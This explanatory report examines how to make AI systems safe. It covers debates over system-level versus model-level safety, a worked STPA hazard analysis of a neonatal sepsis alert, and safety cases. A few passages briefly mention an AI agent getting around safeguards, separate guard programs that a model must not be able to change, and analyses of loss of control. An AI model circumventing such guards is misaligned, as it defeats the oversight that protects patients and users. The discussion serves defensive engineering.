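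In his first example, a facial recognition program becomes more harmful as it becomes more accurate, because the government using it wants to persecute a minority. In his second, an AI weather forecast for pilots can be wrong without endangering anyone, because crews receive live measurements and are trained for sudden changes in weather. The experts discussed system safety in the body of their report, but Dobbe complained that it was missing from their executive summary and recommendations.

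Dobbe went further and called "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron because of what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but nothing physical stops a programmer from adding another function or patch, until nobody understands what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. For many safety-critical uses, he recommends simpler models or other solutions that engineers can analyse. The pharmacy might replace its chat agent with a web form that shows the customer's current prescriptions with a button beside each.

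That advice is sensible where a form would be enough. But "oxymoron" is too strong a word, as Dobbe's own weather example suggests. If a safe system can contain an unreliable forecast, it can also contain an unreliable general-purpose model, as long as something else catches the errors. Dobbe's reasoning supports the narrower conclusion that a developer cannot promise that a general-purpose model will be safe in every use customers may find for it.

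### The engineering of critical systems

Bloomfield and Rushby come to the question from aviation and nuclear power. They summarise how engineers develop a critical system, such as an autopilot, in eight simplified steps:

1. Describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather and the ways in which sensors fail.
2. State what the system must do in that environment, such as hold the aircraft within a range of altitudes.
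3. Analyse the hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command.
4. Write safety requirements, which constrain what the system does and set acceptable failure rates.
5. Check that these requirements deal with every hazard, including new ones. A fire suppression system, for example, can itself fail.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
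8. Make an overall case, with evidence, that the work justifies confidence in the system.

Engineers often repeat steps because a design choice may introduce a hazard that nobody had considered. Most of the thinking about harm happens before anyone has decided how the autopilot will work. Bloomfield and Rushby use the 737 MAX as an example of what happens when that thinking goes wrong.

AI disrupts this process in two places. Nobody understands a trained model well enough to specify and verify its behaviour in the usual way. A company that sells a general-purpose model also doesn't know whether the model will be used in a pharmacy or a bank, so it cannot describe the environment or analyse the hazards there. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the builders of each application must do this instead. They suggest that model developers study representative uses in detail, and ask which general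 claims about a model would help those builders most.

They found little of this in the company and national AI safety frameworks they had examined by 2025. Those frameworks relied on weak evidence such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and on adjustments to the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to a fox guarding a henhouse. They prefer a guard, a separate and much simpler program that checks what the model does while the system runs. The pharmacy could use one that compares every order with the doctor's latest instruction and blocks any that differ.

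The system boundary should also include how a company delivers its service. Bloomfield and Rushby mention CrowdStrike, a security firm whose faulty update crashed computers around the world in 2024. An AI company that updates a model for all its customers at once could cause a similar failure, and testing the model's answers in a laboratory would not reveal that risk.

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aircraft certification also gives work on individual parts a role. The US regulator doesn't certify software as a separate item, but engineers expect all aircraft software to have certain qualities, just as they expect good metal in a wing. Its makers must follow disciplined coding practices, test it and keep track of versions. Bloomfield and Rushby say that much of the discussion of AI assurance concerns qualities of this kind. They consider these qualities necessary, but they also want an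 analysis of the hazards in the particular setting.

### Harm in its setting

Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang make a similar case for public policy in *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI regulation to the response to Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. After the levees broke, the authorities built a flood control system for $14.5 billion. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and stronger levees don't fix those problems. Similarly, they argue that total harm may hardly change even if every AI company reduces the dangers of its own product.

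Mulligan, Marda and Wang recommend that policymakers start with a harm and then look for the best places to prevent it. Their main example is sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. Real images of this kind can end up in training data. They think the companies assembling the data are better placed to remove these images than model developers are, since one cleaned dataset benefits every model trained on it. Charities that work with victims can help identify the images. Model developers can test whether their models produce new ones, and payment companies can refuse business from sites that sell them. A 2025 US law requires platforms to take the images down when a victim gives notice.

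This division of work is plausible, and nobody would arrive at it by studying models alone. However, the essay describes promises and laws but gives no figures on whether the abuse declined.

### Whether safety can belong to a model

Supporters of whole-system analysis make two different claims and often switch between them. The weak claim is that a safe model is not enough to make a system safe. The strong claim is that calling a model safe or unsafe is meaningless without saying where it will be used.

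Jeffrey Snover, a retired Microsoft and Google engineer, argues in *AI Safety Is a Category Error* (2026) that only whole systems, not their components, can be safe or unsafe. He wrote it after a workshop on STAMP. He compares a model to a hard disk, which is dangerous when it holds the only copy of a hospital's records but harmless when it holds one of many copies kept in several cities. He also imagines an AI model in an app that can give only two answers, "hot dog" and "not hot dog". However clever the model is, the worst it can do in that app is give a wrong label. The same model could kill someone if it gave advice in a rural emergency room with no doctor to check it.

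If "safe" means that a whole system avoids losses, then Snover is right, but only about how to use the word. The pharmacy's engineer may have to choose between two models, and she will want to know which invents fewer doses. Snover accepts that she needs to know this. His first instruction to engineers is to understand the flaws of their components, and he complains that AI models come with vague "categories of concern" instead of the error rates that come with a disk. Somebody has to test models to produce better figures, and most people would call that safety work.

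Aviation practice does not support the strong claim either. The US regulator certifies engines separately from the aeroplanes that use them. An engine's certificate doesn't show that any particular aeroplane is safe, but the regulator evidently thinks some questions about an engine deserve their own formal answer.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took a more careful position in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), which is mainly concerned with misuse. A criminal who wants a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a harmful link, can ask a model for an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is never shown to the model. To stop such requests reliably, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences to be outside the model, for example in the scanners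 that check incoming mail.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. AI-generated sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so it is important to train models to refuse requests for them. They originally gave non-consensual sexual images of adults as another example, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person consented. Developers can still choose to block all nude images, which they consider a reasonable tradeoff, whereas blocking all emails would be absurd. So the model is a good place for a safeguard when the harm is visible in the output, or when little is lost by refusing a whole category.

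Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its setting. He thought that finding the best place for a measure takes skill, and that blanket statements excluding either level do not help. The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor grant prove him right on this and refute the strong claim as a general rule, since some statements about a model hold across nearly every setting where people will use it.

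The weak claim is much harder to refute. A perfect model would still have repeated the old dose at the pharmacy, because nothing in the customer's record showed the new one. A more capable model might have asked the patient whether her doctor had changed anything. Even then, the pharmacy's instructions would have to allow the question, and the patient would have to know the answer. But hardly anyone denies the weak claim, and O'Keefe doesn't either, so it doesn't help the engineer decide how to divide her six weeks.

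### Widely used and highly capable models

One practical argument for starting with the model is that its flaws carry into every product that uses it, and a general-purpose model may be part of thousands. Suppose 1,000 businesses use a model that readily reveals customers' addresses. If nine out of ten add their own protection, 100 remain exposed, but if the developer corrects the model, all 1,000 benefit, including those that had never heard of the problem. Bloomfield and Rushby lend this argument some support by warning that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

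The advantage shrinks as the number of developers grows, because a correction to one model does nothing for customers of another. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that this growth makes it less feasible to control which AI systems exist and how they spread. They recommend that society also prepare for the capabilities that will spread anyway. A correction to the model also cannot help when the danger depends on facts that only the deployer has, such as the length of the pharmacy's queue. The model still matters, and an analyst who starts from the whole system can conclude that the developer is best placed to act, as Mulligan, Marda and Wang do for images that a model generates.

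A more serious difficulty is that a very capable model may not behave like an ordinary component. Snover's hot-dog app is safe because its engineer has removed almost everything the model could do, but an agent that can browse the web, write programs and send messages would be much less useful if it were restricted so tightly. An agent trying to complete a task may also get around a safeguard in a way its designers did not foresee, which a hard disk cannot do. Rick Korzekwa's *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023) makes a related complaint, that many proposed policies "fail to confront the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI".

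Supporters of STAMP reply that it was never limited to passive parts. Its controllers include people, who have goals and mistaken beliefs and sometimes break the rules, and Dobbe puts AI in the same category. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's methods to look for ways people could lose control of an AI system. This reply works less well for actions that nobody has thought of than for those the analyst knows the model can take, because the analysis will leave out the unknown ones. The more capable the model, the more a whole-system analysis depends on good tests of what it can do. A guard also helps, because it can block a wrong order whatever the model's reason for placing it, as long as the model cannot change the guard.

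### Where the boundary should stop

Critics can also say that once the system includes people, companies and regulators, the analysis covers everything and so can't help anyone make a decision. Dobbe's 2025 paper illustrates this risk, as it discusses fossil fuels, inequality and the influence of billionaires on elections before it defines system safety. These may all matter, but the pharmacy's engineer can't do anything about them before her agent goes live.

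In his earlier chapter, Dobbe sensibly draws the boundary around conditions that contribute to accidents and that the designers can at least partly control. For the pharmacy, this includes the queue, the pharmacist's hourly target and the label's print size, but not the patient's eyesight. Mulligan, Marda and Wang would similarly have deployers assess their intended use, working backwards from its possible harms, and leave wider risks to others. Policymakers need limits too, and Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, expect measures to work better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and whoever is best placed to prevent it.

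The rule's result depends on who applies it. The engineer may have no power over the pharmacist's target, while her manager can change it in an afternoon, so an analysis she does alone could leave out one of the main dangers. She needs to draw the boundary with someone who has authority over staffing. Some conditions will still be outside everyone's control, such as a surgery that takes three days to send a new prescription. She can record the longest delay the pharmacy's checks can tolerate and ask the staff who receive the prescriptions to tell her when a surgery exceeds it.

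## How a hazard analysis of an AI system is done

After setting the system's boundary, an analyst has to find out what could go wrong inside it. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, has four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, maps who controls what, asks how each control action could lead to a hazard, and works out why that might happen.

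*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies these steps to a Dutch alert for sepsis in babies born very early. The case is useful for learning because the model is simple and most of the difficulty lies in how people use it. The body of the paper gives only a selection of entries, so this example also includes invented ones. Entries from the paper are labelled "published" and invented entries are labelled "added".

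### The sepsis alert

Late-onset sepsis is an infection that begins more than three days after birth. It can kill a preterm baby within hours, but its early signs are vague, and the first laboratory tests often come late and are inconclusive. Doctors therefore tend to start treatment before they can confirm the infection. According to the Dutch AI coalition NLAIC, in 60% of cases at the neonatal intensive care unit in Utrecht, doctors gave antibiotics as a precaution and the blood tests then came back negative.

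Van den Berg and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, built the algorithm from the records of babies born at 32 weeks or earlier. They compared 292 babies who had late-onset sepsis with 1,497 who did not. The algorithm uses heart rate and blood oxygen, which the ward already measures continuously. The version they evaluated is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. (Rismani and colleagues call it linear regression, which is a close relative.)

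The algorithm is useful but makes many mistakes. Given one baby with sepsis and one without, at the moment doctors first suspected the illness, it would score the baby with sepsis higher about 73% of the time. The researchers also ran it on past records, with a new prediction every hour. They limited it to three alarms a day to avoid alarm fatigue, in which staff hear so many alarms that they stop responding properly. Within that limit, it detected at least 47% of the sepsis cases before doctors had suspected them.

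### Step 1: losses, hazards and the boundary

The published analysis has four losses:

- L1: death or injury of a preterm infant
- L2: lost time
- L3: damage to the reputation of the doctor in charge
- L4: a breach of patient privacy

Leveson and Thomas suggest finding losses by listing everyone with a stake in the system, asking what each person values, and turning each value into a loss. Parents have a stake in this system, and a false alarm at night could frighten them badly, but none of the four losses covers them. An analyst could add "distress to parents" as a fifth. If she doesn't, it will probably stay out of the analysis, because every later entry has to lead back to a loss on the list.

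Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the sepsis case and analysed each one separately. The first covers collecting and preparing the data, the second building and testing the model, and the third using the alert on the ward. The ward boundary includes the alert software, the monitors, the nurses, the doctors and the unit's managers. It excludes how fast an infection spreads through a small patient's body, which nobody on the ward controls.

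One published hazard is "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient", which leads to L1. Another, where the system boundary is drawn around model-building, is a model that "does not meet performance requirements". Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to describe a state of the whole system and leave out individual components, which neither hazard quite does. A sick baby could go untreated because of a misdiagnosis, but also because a prescription was lost after a correct diagnosis.

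Three added hazards are closer to that advice:

- H1: An infant with sepsis goes without effective treatment (L1, L3).
- H2: An infant receives antibiotics or blood tests without good reason to suspect infection (L1, L2).
- H3: Someone with no right to see an infant's data can see them (L4).

H2 needs careful wording. If it were "an infant without sepsis receives antibiotics", the opposite would be a constraint that no such infant ever receives them. No hospital could meet that constraint, since doctors must often start treatment before the results arrive. Leveson and Thomas make the same point with "aircraft in flight", a state that can lead to a loss but nobody wants to prevent. They also recommend listing no more than about seven to ten hazards, and avoiding the word "unsafe" in them because the hazards are supposed to define it.

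### Step 2: the control structure

The analyst now draws the control structure, a map of who or what directs whom. Controllers with the most authority go at the top, commands run down and feedback runs up. Each controller has a decision rule and a model of the process it controls (the "process model" in Leveson's account of accidents).

The table shows a simple control structure for the ward. Only the action of ordering a blood test comes from published work, and the rest is added.

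| Controller | Decision rule | Picture of the process | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit managers | Keep alarms and workload at a level staff can handle | How busy the staff are and how well the alert works | Set the alarm threshold; set staffing for each shift | Monthly count of alarms; complaints from staff |
| Doctor | Test when sepsis seems possible; treat when it seems likely | How likely this infant is to have sepsis | Order a blood test; give antibiotics; pause an infant's alarms | Examination, nurses' reports, alarms, laboratory results |
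| Nurse | Keep sensors on except when care requires removing them | Whether the sensors are reading properly | Keep the heart-rate and oxygen sensors attached | The monitor's display; the infant's appearance |

The analyst can check this map by taking each responsibility in turn and asking what the controller must know to carry it out. Managers who set the alarm threshold need to know how many cases of sepsis the alert missed. But their feedback is a count of alarms, and a missed case produces no alarm, so they could raise or lower the threshold for years without learning how many cases are missed as a result. Leveson and Thomas note that simply drawing the map can make such flaws "painfully obvious".

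Rismani and colleagues found missing feedback between teams in all three cases they studied. For example, people who build a model often use data that another group collected earlier and have no regular way to report problems back to that group.

An arrow on the map means only that one controller can send a command to another, which may not obey it. Disobeying can be safer, as when a pilot refuses an air traffic control instruction that would endanger the flight.

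### When doctors must obey the alert

The table has no row for the alert software, on the assumption that doctors are free to ignore its alarms. An alarm is then a form of feedback, like a laboratory result. Rismani and colleagues point out that this depends on the hospital's rules. If the hospital requires doctors to act on an alarm, the alarm becomes a control action and the software moves above the doctor on the map.

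Suppose a hospital decides that every alarm must lead to a blood test (added). The software now needs its own row. Its decision rule is to require a test whenever the probability passes the threshold. It represents the infant only as a single probability, and its only feedback is heart rate and oxygen. The doctor can also see the infant's skin colour and knows about yesterday's operation, but under the new rule this knowledge no longer affects whether the test happens.

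This arrangement creates a hazard that the voluntary one mostly avoids. Van den Berg and colleagues sensibly excluded from the model any variable that would reveal that doctors already suspected sepsis, because the alert is supposed to detect sepsis before they do. But without those variables, the software has no record of a blood sample that a nurse took an hour ago. It could require a second sample from the same small baby, and later a third. A doctor who was free to choose would normally wait for the first result.

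Rismani and colleagues think that mapping control in this way helps to establish who is accountable for a harm, but it does so only if the map includes the people who set the rules. A doctor who took a needless third sample was following the software, which was applying a rule that the managers wrote. If the map left out the managers, it would not show who was accountable for the needless sample.

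Some hospital units make an alert part of a fuller procedure. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* describes a guideline that one neonatal unit introduced in January 2018, which combined heart rate variability monitoring with blood tests for signs of inflammation. With such a guideline, staff do not have to rely on the monitor alone.

It can be hard to decide whether something is feedback or a command. Leveson and Thomas reassure beginners that a wrong choice usually has little effect on the results. For example, an analyst who labels a compulsory alarm as feedback will not ask in the third step what happens if the alarm is missing, but she will in the fourth.

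### Step 3: unsafe control actions

The table of controllers contains six actions. For each one, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazard if the controller:

- withholds it,
- gives it,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

Asking four questions about each of six actions gives 24 questions. A compulsory alert adds a seventh action and brings the total to 28. The answers below were all added for this report and cover the doctor's three actions.

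| Action | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Stopped too soon or applied too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a blood test | Infant has sepsis (H1) | A test has just come back negative and there are no new signs (H2) | Ordered hours after sepsis begins (H1) | Does not apply |
| Give antibiotics | Infant has sepsis (H1) | Infant has no signs of infection (H2) | Given before the blood sample, so the test may miss the bacteria (H1, H2) | Stopped before the infection clears (H1); continued after tests rule it out (H2) |
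| Pause alarms | A nurse is moving the sensors, which sets off false alarms (H2) | Infant is getting worse (H1) | Paused after the false alarm has sounded (H2) | Still paused after the nurse has finished (H1) |

The question about duration does not apply to ordering a test, because the doctor orders it at a single moment. Other questions have more than one answer, as in the antibiotics row.

Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe control action in five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. One entry from the table would read, "The doctor (controller) orders too late (type) a blood test (action) when an infant has sepsis (context), leading to H1 (hazard)." The analyst also has to define "too late" but can leave the number blank until the doctors supply one, as Leveson and Thomas do in their handbook's examples.

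Each entry needs a context, because an action that was always dangerous would not belong in the system. The context must describe the real situation, such as "when an infant has sepsis", and not what the controller believes. Writing "when the doctor wrongly thinks the infant is well" puts one possible cause into the entry and may hide the others. An entry stays in the table even if a safeguard exists. A nurse might well notice that a test is overdue, but analysts using STPA assume the worst case, in which she is busy with another baby.

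Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete", but that claim does not cover the contexts, which come from the analyst's knowledge of the ward. An analyst who has never watched a nurse change a sensor would probably miss many of the contexts that belong in the row on pausing alarms.

One published entry, from the boundary around data preparation, is that the team preparing the data might choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis, such as an order for a blood culture. A model trained on these records could learn to detect the order and score well in tests, but on the ward it would raise an alarm only after a doctor had become suspicious. Ordinary accuracy figures would not expose this serious error. However, van den Berg and colleagues had deliberately avoided the same error, and their paper was the main source for the analysis. The entry therefore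 shows that STPA can include this kind of mistake, but it is weak evidence that STPA would have uncovered it without that paper.

### Step 4: loss scenarios and constraints

In the final step, the analyst looks for loss scenarios. She has to explain why a controller might take an unsafe action, such as a doctor ordering the blood test late, and why a safe action might have no effect.

Leveson and Thomas list four general reasons for an unsafe action: the controller breaks down, its decision rule is poor, another controller gives it a bad command, or its model of the process is wrong. Their example of a wrong model is an aircraft whose automatic brakes do not come on after landing. The anti-skid function can briefly make the measured wheel speed drop to zero, so the braking computer treats the aircraft as already stopped.

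Several scenarios could lead to a baby with sepsis getting a blood test too late:

- The doctor does not understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test first (published).
- So many alarms are false that the doctor leaves this one until the end of her round (added).
- No alarm sounds, and the doctor takes this as a sign that the baby is well (added).
- A sensor has slipped off, and the screen looks the same as it would for a healthy baby (added).
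- The doctor orders the test in time, but the sample waits overnight for the laboratory to open (added).

The laboratory delay is a case of a safe action that has no effect. The false-alarm scenario describes the alarm fatigue that van den Berg and colleagues tried to avoid. Suppose a unit has 20 babies, two of them with sepsis, and the alert sounds once a day for each baby. Then 18 of the 20 daily alarms are false, and a doctor who has answered several false alarms may be slow to answer the next one.

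The hazard of an alert staying silent is easier to overlook. Before the hospital had the alert, a doctor with a slight doubt about a baby might have ordered a test straight away. Now she might see no alarm and wait an hour. But for up to 53% of the babies with sepsis in the simulation, the alert gave no warning before doctors became suspicious. The alert could therefore delay treatment for the babies it misses, even if it speeds up treatment for those it detects. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* stresses the possibility of scenarios like this, in which nothing has broken down and the AI is operating exactly as its developers trained it. A study on a ward would be needed to find out whether doctors would really wait.

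The analyst then turns each scenario into a safety constraint, and she can trace every constraint back to a loss:

1. Constraint: doctors must order a blood test whenever they suspect sepsis, even if the alert is silent.
2. Loss scenario: no alarm sounds, and the doctor takes this as a sign that the baby is well.
3. Unsafe control action: the doctor orders a blood test too late when an infant has sepsis.
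4. Hazard: an infant with sepsis goes without effective treatment (H1).
5. Loss: death or injury of a preterm infant (L1).

If a manager later wants to shorten the ward's procedures by cutting the sentence about silent alerts, she can follow this chain to see what the sentence is for. The analyst can also use the links to check her own work. If an unsafe action leads to none of her hazards, she has probably missed a hazard and should go back to the first step.

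A written instruction is weak protection on a busy night, so the analyst should look for stronger safeguards. The screen could show when the system has too little data to make a prediction. The managers could also review every confirmed case of sepsis in which the alert did not go off, and check how long the baby waited for a test. This would give them the feedback they lacked in the second step.

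### A checklist for the same alert

A hospital could instead use a checklist. A plausible one (added) might contain these items:

- The hospital has tested the alert on its own patients' records.
- The developers have reported its accuracy separately for boys and girls and for different birth weights.
- A named doctor has approved the alarm threshold.
- All staff have completed training.
- Each alarm shows the measurements behind it.
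- Only authorised staff can open the data, and the system logs each access.
- The software has the latest security updates.
- Staff have a procedure for when the software is down.
- The hospital keeps a record of each software version.
- A named person can switch the alert off.

This list covers much of the same ground as the analysis. It protects patients' privacy (H3). The items on training and on showing the measurements address both the published scenario in which a doctor does not understand an alarm and the published hazard of a model whose output people cannot interpret. A hospital could think of either precaution without a control structure.

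The list has an item for when the software is down, but none for when it is running normally and no alarm sounds. It also has no item for repeated blood tests under a compulsory rule. The threshold item requires a named doctor's approval and would pass even if that doctor never learned about the missed cases. The list also omits an overnight wait at the laboratory, because the laboratory is not part of the product it covers.

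The analysis, in turn, misses several things on the list. None of its entries covers security updates. Leveson and Thomas give analysts a way to cover attacks, by asking in the fourth step how an adversary could alter each command or piece of feedback, but analysts have to choose to do this. The analysis also doesn't cover whether the alert works equally well for the smallest babies. An analyst could check this under H1, which applies to every infant, but the list requires it. Finally, the analysis omits the record of software versions, which the hospital would need to investigate an accident.

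Each method could incorporate the other's findings. "The procedure tells doctors to test on suspicion even when there is no alert" would make a good checklist item, but someone has to think of the problem first. Because this example is invented, it can't show how often real teams would find such problems.

### How the researchers did the study

From September 2022 to December 2023, Rismani and colleagues studied whether STPA needs major changes before people can use it on AI. They chose three cases with different kinds of model. In the sepsis case, a doctor makes the final decision. The second case is a system that researchers in Canada are developing to set insulin doses for people with diabetes who use an artificial pancreas. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and no person approves each dose. The third case is about artists who use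 text-to-image models to make storyboards for videos.

The lead author carried out all three analyses. For the sepsis alert, she held one preliminary meeting with the developer and data scientist and relied mainly on the published paper. For the insulin system, she met two reinforcement learning researchers every month. For the image models, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 model developers and artists who work with the models. Her co-authors reviewed each analysis, and the team compared the results with other research and consulted specialists. The team used three boundaries for each case and drew a control diagram for each boundary, making nine in total.

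She then turned this experience into PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a step-by-step guideline for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and the authors clarified the language in response. A pilot this small can reveal confusing instructions but can't establish that beginners who follow PHASE will find the important hazards. The study also did not compare PHASE with another method, so the authors' conclusion that STPA suits AI is based on their own experience using it. They acknowledge that PHASE takes expertise and time.

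### What AI changes in the method

The four steps carried over to AI with few changes. The largest change to the first step was a wider search for losses, because people disagree about what counts as harm from AI, while everyone agrees that an aircraft crash is a loss. Rismani and colleagues recommend that analysts consult published lists of AI harms, the industry's regulations, and the communities the system affects.

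PHASE sorts losses into three groups. Safety-critical losses include death and injury, performance-related losses include wasted time and money, and sociotechnical losses include breaches of privacy and loss of autonomy. The six losses in the image case are losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation, none of which involves physical injury. An artist might care most about creativity while the company cares about efficiency, and the analysis gives them a reason to discuss this at the start. Leveson and Thomas's definition already allows any loss that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so PHASE mainly changes which losses analysts look for. Leveson and Thomas also allow analysts to rank losses, which seems wise when one table lists both a baby's death and damage to a doctor's reputation.

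Machine learning makes the second step harder. In older systems, a programmer wrote the controller's decision rule, and the analyst could read it. Developers of a machine learning model choose its training data and design, but they do not directly choose what it learns, and sometimes they do not understand what it has learned. Rismani and colleagues say that this limits an analyst's ability to draw a boundary around the model itself, since a boundary should enclose things that someone can control.

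The difficulty of the analysis depends on the model. The sepsis algorithm is a short formula, and medical experts who examined how much each input contributed found the result clinically relevant. Nobody can read a text-to-image model's decision rule this way, so the analyst has to rely on tests of its behavior and put most of her constraints on things that people set directly, such as the threshold of a filter that blocks harmful prompts. The insulin system is even harder to analyze because its model is itself a controller and may keep learning, so its decision rule can change after the analysis is finished.

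For the third step, Rismani and colleagues describe three types of unsafe control action they found in AI systems. The first is a malfunction, such as a pump that doesn't release enough insulin. The second is a poor design decision or misuse, such as a badly chosen filter threshold. The third is poor communication, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before a launch. These types overlap with the causes analysts look for in the fourth step. They are useful reminders, but an analyst who used them instead of the four questions could forget to ask about timing.

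PHASE inherits some of STPA's weaknesses. It treats every relationship as control and feedback, which poorly describes people who decide things together. A doctor and an experienced nurse, for example, may reach a decision that neither ordered. The results also depend on the analysts' values and assumptions. Rismani and colleagues warn that a company could use a badly done analysis to justify an unsafe design, a complaint people also make about box-ticking.

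### Related and later work

PHASE came out as a preprint in October 2024, and no journal or conference version seems to have followed. Two of its authors had already published a related conference paper, *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon, 2023). That paper applied STPA and FMEA, an older method that examines a system part by part, to the development and use of text-to-image models. It found that both methods could reveal social and ethical risks, although neither was designed to do so.

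Other researchers have since adapted hazard analysis to AI. *E-LENS* (2025) uses STPA to check AI systems against ethical requirements, and counts a loss of fairness or reputation as a loss in its own right. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends doing the analysis early in development. It criticizes most attempts to predict harm from machine learning for concentrating on the model and overlooking other controls, such as human oversight and changes to the user interface. The constraint about the silent sepsis alert is one such control, because a hospital could adopt it without changing the model.

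*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites the work of Rismani and her co-authors and applies STPA to the most advanced AI models. One of its constraints is that a system's safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This follows the handbook's advice by stating a condition for the whole system and leaving the solution open. But it is much harder to confirm than a rule about blood tests, because a hospital can look up when a doctor ordered a test, while a developer would need tests that reveal everything important the model can do.

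## The case for combining both in a safety case

The hospital with the sepsis alert now has two documents. Its hazard analysis contains constraints, such as testing patients when sepsis is suspected, even if the alert has not fired. Its checklist confirms ordinary precautions, such as staff training. Neither document gives a reason to believe that the alert is safe enough to use. A safety case does, because it is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

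Supporters of safety cases use the hazard analysis to determine what the hospital has to show, and the checklist to confirm that staff have done routine tasks. The safety case combines both in an argument that other people can challenge one step at a time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare organisations and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most advanced AI models. Buhl and colleagues liked their flexibility, because developers can choose methods that suit a particular system and keep using safety cases as the technology changes.

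### A short safety case for the sepsis alert

The safety case below is invented, and a real one would be much longer.

| Part | Content | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | With the alert in use, infants with sepsis on this ward wait no longer for treatment, on average, than they did before | Hazard analysis (H1) |
| Context | Infants born at 32 weeks or earlier; one neonatal unit; one version of the software; doctors free to test without an alarm | Hazard analysis (boundary and control structure) |
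| Sub-claim 1 | The unit controls every way in which the alert could delay treatment | Hazard analysis (loss scenarios) |
| Evidence for sub-claim 1 | A list of loss scenarios, each with its constraint; a trial in which staff timed the blood test for every confirmed case | Hazard analysis and trial |
| Sub-claim 2 | The routine precautions that these controls rely on are in place | Hazard analysis, plus standard practice |
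| Evidence for sub-claim 2 | The completed checklist, with a name and date beside each item | Checklist |
| Recorded doubt | The trial included only 12 cases of sepsis, so it could have missed a delay. The head of the unit accepts this for six months, while staff time every new case | A reviewer from another unit |

The top claim covers only one hazard. Needless antibiotics (H2) and breaches of privacy (H3) would need claims of their own.

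Making a checklist item part of an argument shows why it matters. The hospital's checklist has an item for recording each software version, which the hazard analysis lacked. The safety case needs that record because the trial is evidence only about the version used in it. Similarly, if a reviewer finds that the night staff never finished their training, sub-claim 2 is false and the top claim loses part of its support, even if the other nine items are ticked.

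### Assurance 2.0

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed stricter rules in *Assurance 2.0* to counter this. They begin with the reasoning, and want the lower claims in an argument to guarantee the claim above them.

The hospital's argument doesn't yet meet that standard. The unit may control every cause of delay that its analysts found, but they may have missed others. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a "side claim" that the hazard analysis found every way the alert could delay treatment, and would want separate evidence for it. The hospital could ask night-shift nurses to look for missing scenarios, though they could never prove that none remained. When a team cannot close a gap like this, it may leave the gap in the argument as long as it says so and gives that step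 special attention. The safety case therefore depends on how good the hazard analysis was.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want teams to weigh evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe compares the probability of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true with the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

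The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for worthless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. Take the claim that doctors order a test on suspicion even when no alert appears. If they do, there might be a 98% chance that the hospital has ticked the training item. If they don't, the chance might still be 90%, because a busy manager would tick it anyway. The tick's weight is then (0.98 − 0.90) ÷ (0.98 + 0.90), or about 0.04. Suppose the trial found no delay, and that this finding had an 80% chance if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false. Its weight is 0.6. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough judgments such as "low" or "high" to numbers. Even a rough judgment would show that the tick is weak evidence of what doctors do at night.

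Bloomfield and Rushby call a specific reason to doubt the argument a defeater. It may weaken the link between the evidence and the claim, as when a trial is too small, or be direct evidence against the claim, such as a record of a baby who waited four hours because no alarm sounded. Teams should search for defeaters as thoroughly as engineers search for hazards. They can answer a defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. Otherwise, they have to accept it openly as a remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a different team write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false. The second team's job is easier because it needs only one strong defeater.

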